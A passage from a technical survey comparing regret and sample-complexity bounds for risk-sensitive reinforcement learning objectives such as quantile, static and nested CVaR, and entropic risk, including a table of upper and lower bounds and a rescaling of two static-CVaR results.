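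$$\frac{T^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{SAK}+T\,e^{\alpha/\rho}.$$

The exponential term covers the episodes before the band is narrow enough. In the coin example, this takes about 5 episodes at $\alpha=0.5$ and about $10^{22}$ at $\alpha=0.51$.

Most of that delay comes from the schedule rather than a need for so much data. If the learner knew $\rho$ and kept the band at that width, the general theorem would give a regret of order $T^2\sqrt{SAK}/\rho$, with no exponential term. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $T\sqrt S$. The first term of the published bound shows no dependence on $\rho$ only because it omits a factor of $\log K$, which is at least $\alpha/\rho$ once the band is narrow enough.

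The regret bound is stated in episodes and assumes that the planning step can be carried out. Before each episode, the algorithm must find the best policy over all transition probabilities consistent with the data, and even evaluating one policy exactly is PP-hard. The theorem does not cover the capped version that Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues ran in their experiment.

### Which bounds can be compared

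The table collects the main results, with $H=1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Objective and data | Main assumptions | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, regret | Total return in [0, 1]; known reward distributions; same transition probabilities at every step | $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ for large $K$ | $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ |
| Quantile, regret | Step rewards in [0, 1]; exact planner | $T^2\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha+Te^{\alpha/\rho}$ | $T\sqrt{AK}/\rho$ |
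| Static CVaR, simulator | Step costs in [0, 1]; transition probabilities may vary by step | $SAT^4/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ | None in this setting |
| Nested CVaR, simulator | Step rewards in [0, 1]; discounting | $SAH^4/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ | $SAH^4/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ for small $\alpha$; claimed $SAH^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ |
| Nested entropic, simulator | Step rewards in [0, 1]; discounting | $SAH^2\min(S,H^2)\,e^{\lambda H}/(\lambda^2\epsilon^2)$ | $SAe^{\lambda H}/(\lambda^2\epsilon^2)$ |
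| Entropic, episodes until a good policy is found | Step rewards in [0, 1]; finite horizon; small $\epsilon$ | $SATe^{\lambda G}/(\lambda^2\epsilon^2)$ | Same order |

Bounds for different objectives do not show which objective is easier in practice, because an error of $\epsilon$ in a nested value means something different from the same error in a static value. Bounds for the same objective are comparable only if they use the same reward scale and unit of data.

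On a common scale, the two upper bounds for static CVaR differ by a factor of $T/\alpha$. With total returns between 0 and 1, Chen's leading term corresponds to $SA/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ episodes, or $SAT/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ observed transitions. For Chávez and Li, total costs can be as large as about $T$, so the same relative accuracy allows an error of $T\epsilon$, and their bound becomes $SAT^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ calls. The extra factor of $T$ arises because their transition probabilities may vary by step. The extra $1/\alpha$ probably comes from their proof, which bounds the variance using only the slope and range of the cost function, without accounting for how rarely a shortfall occurs.
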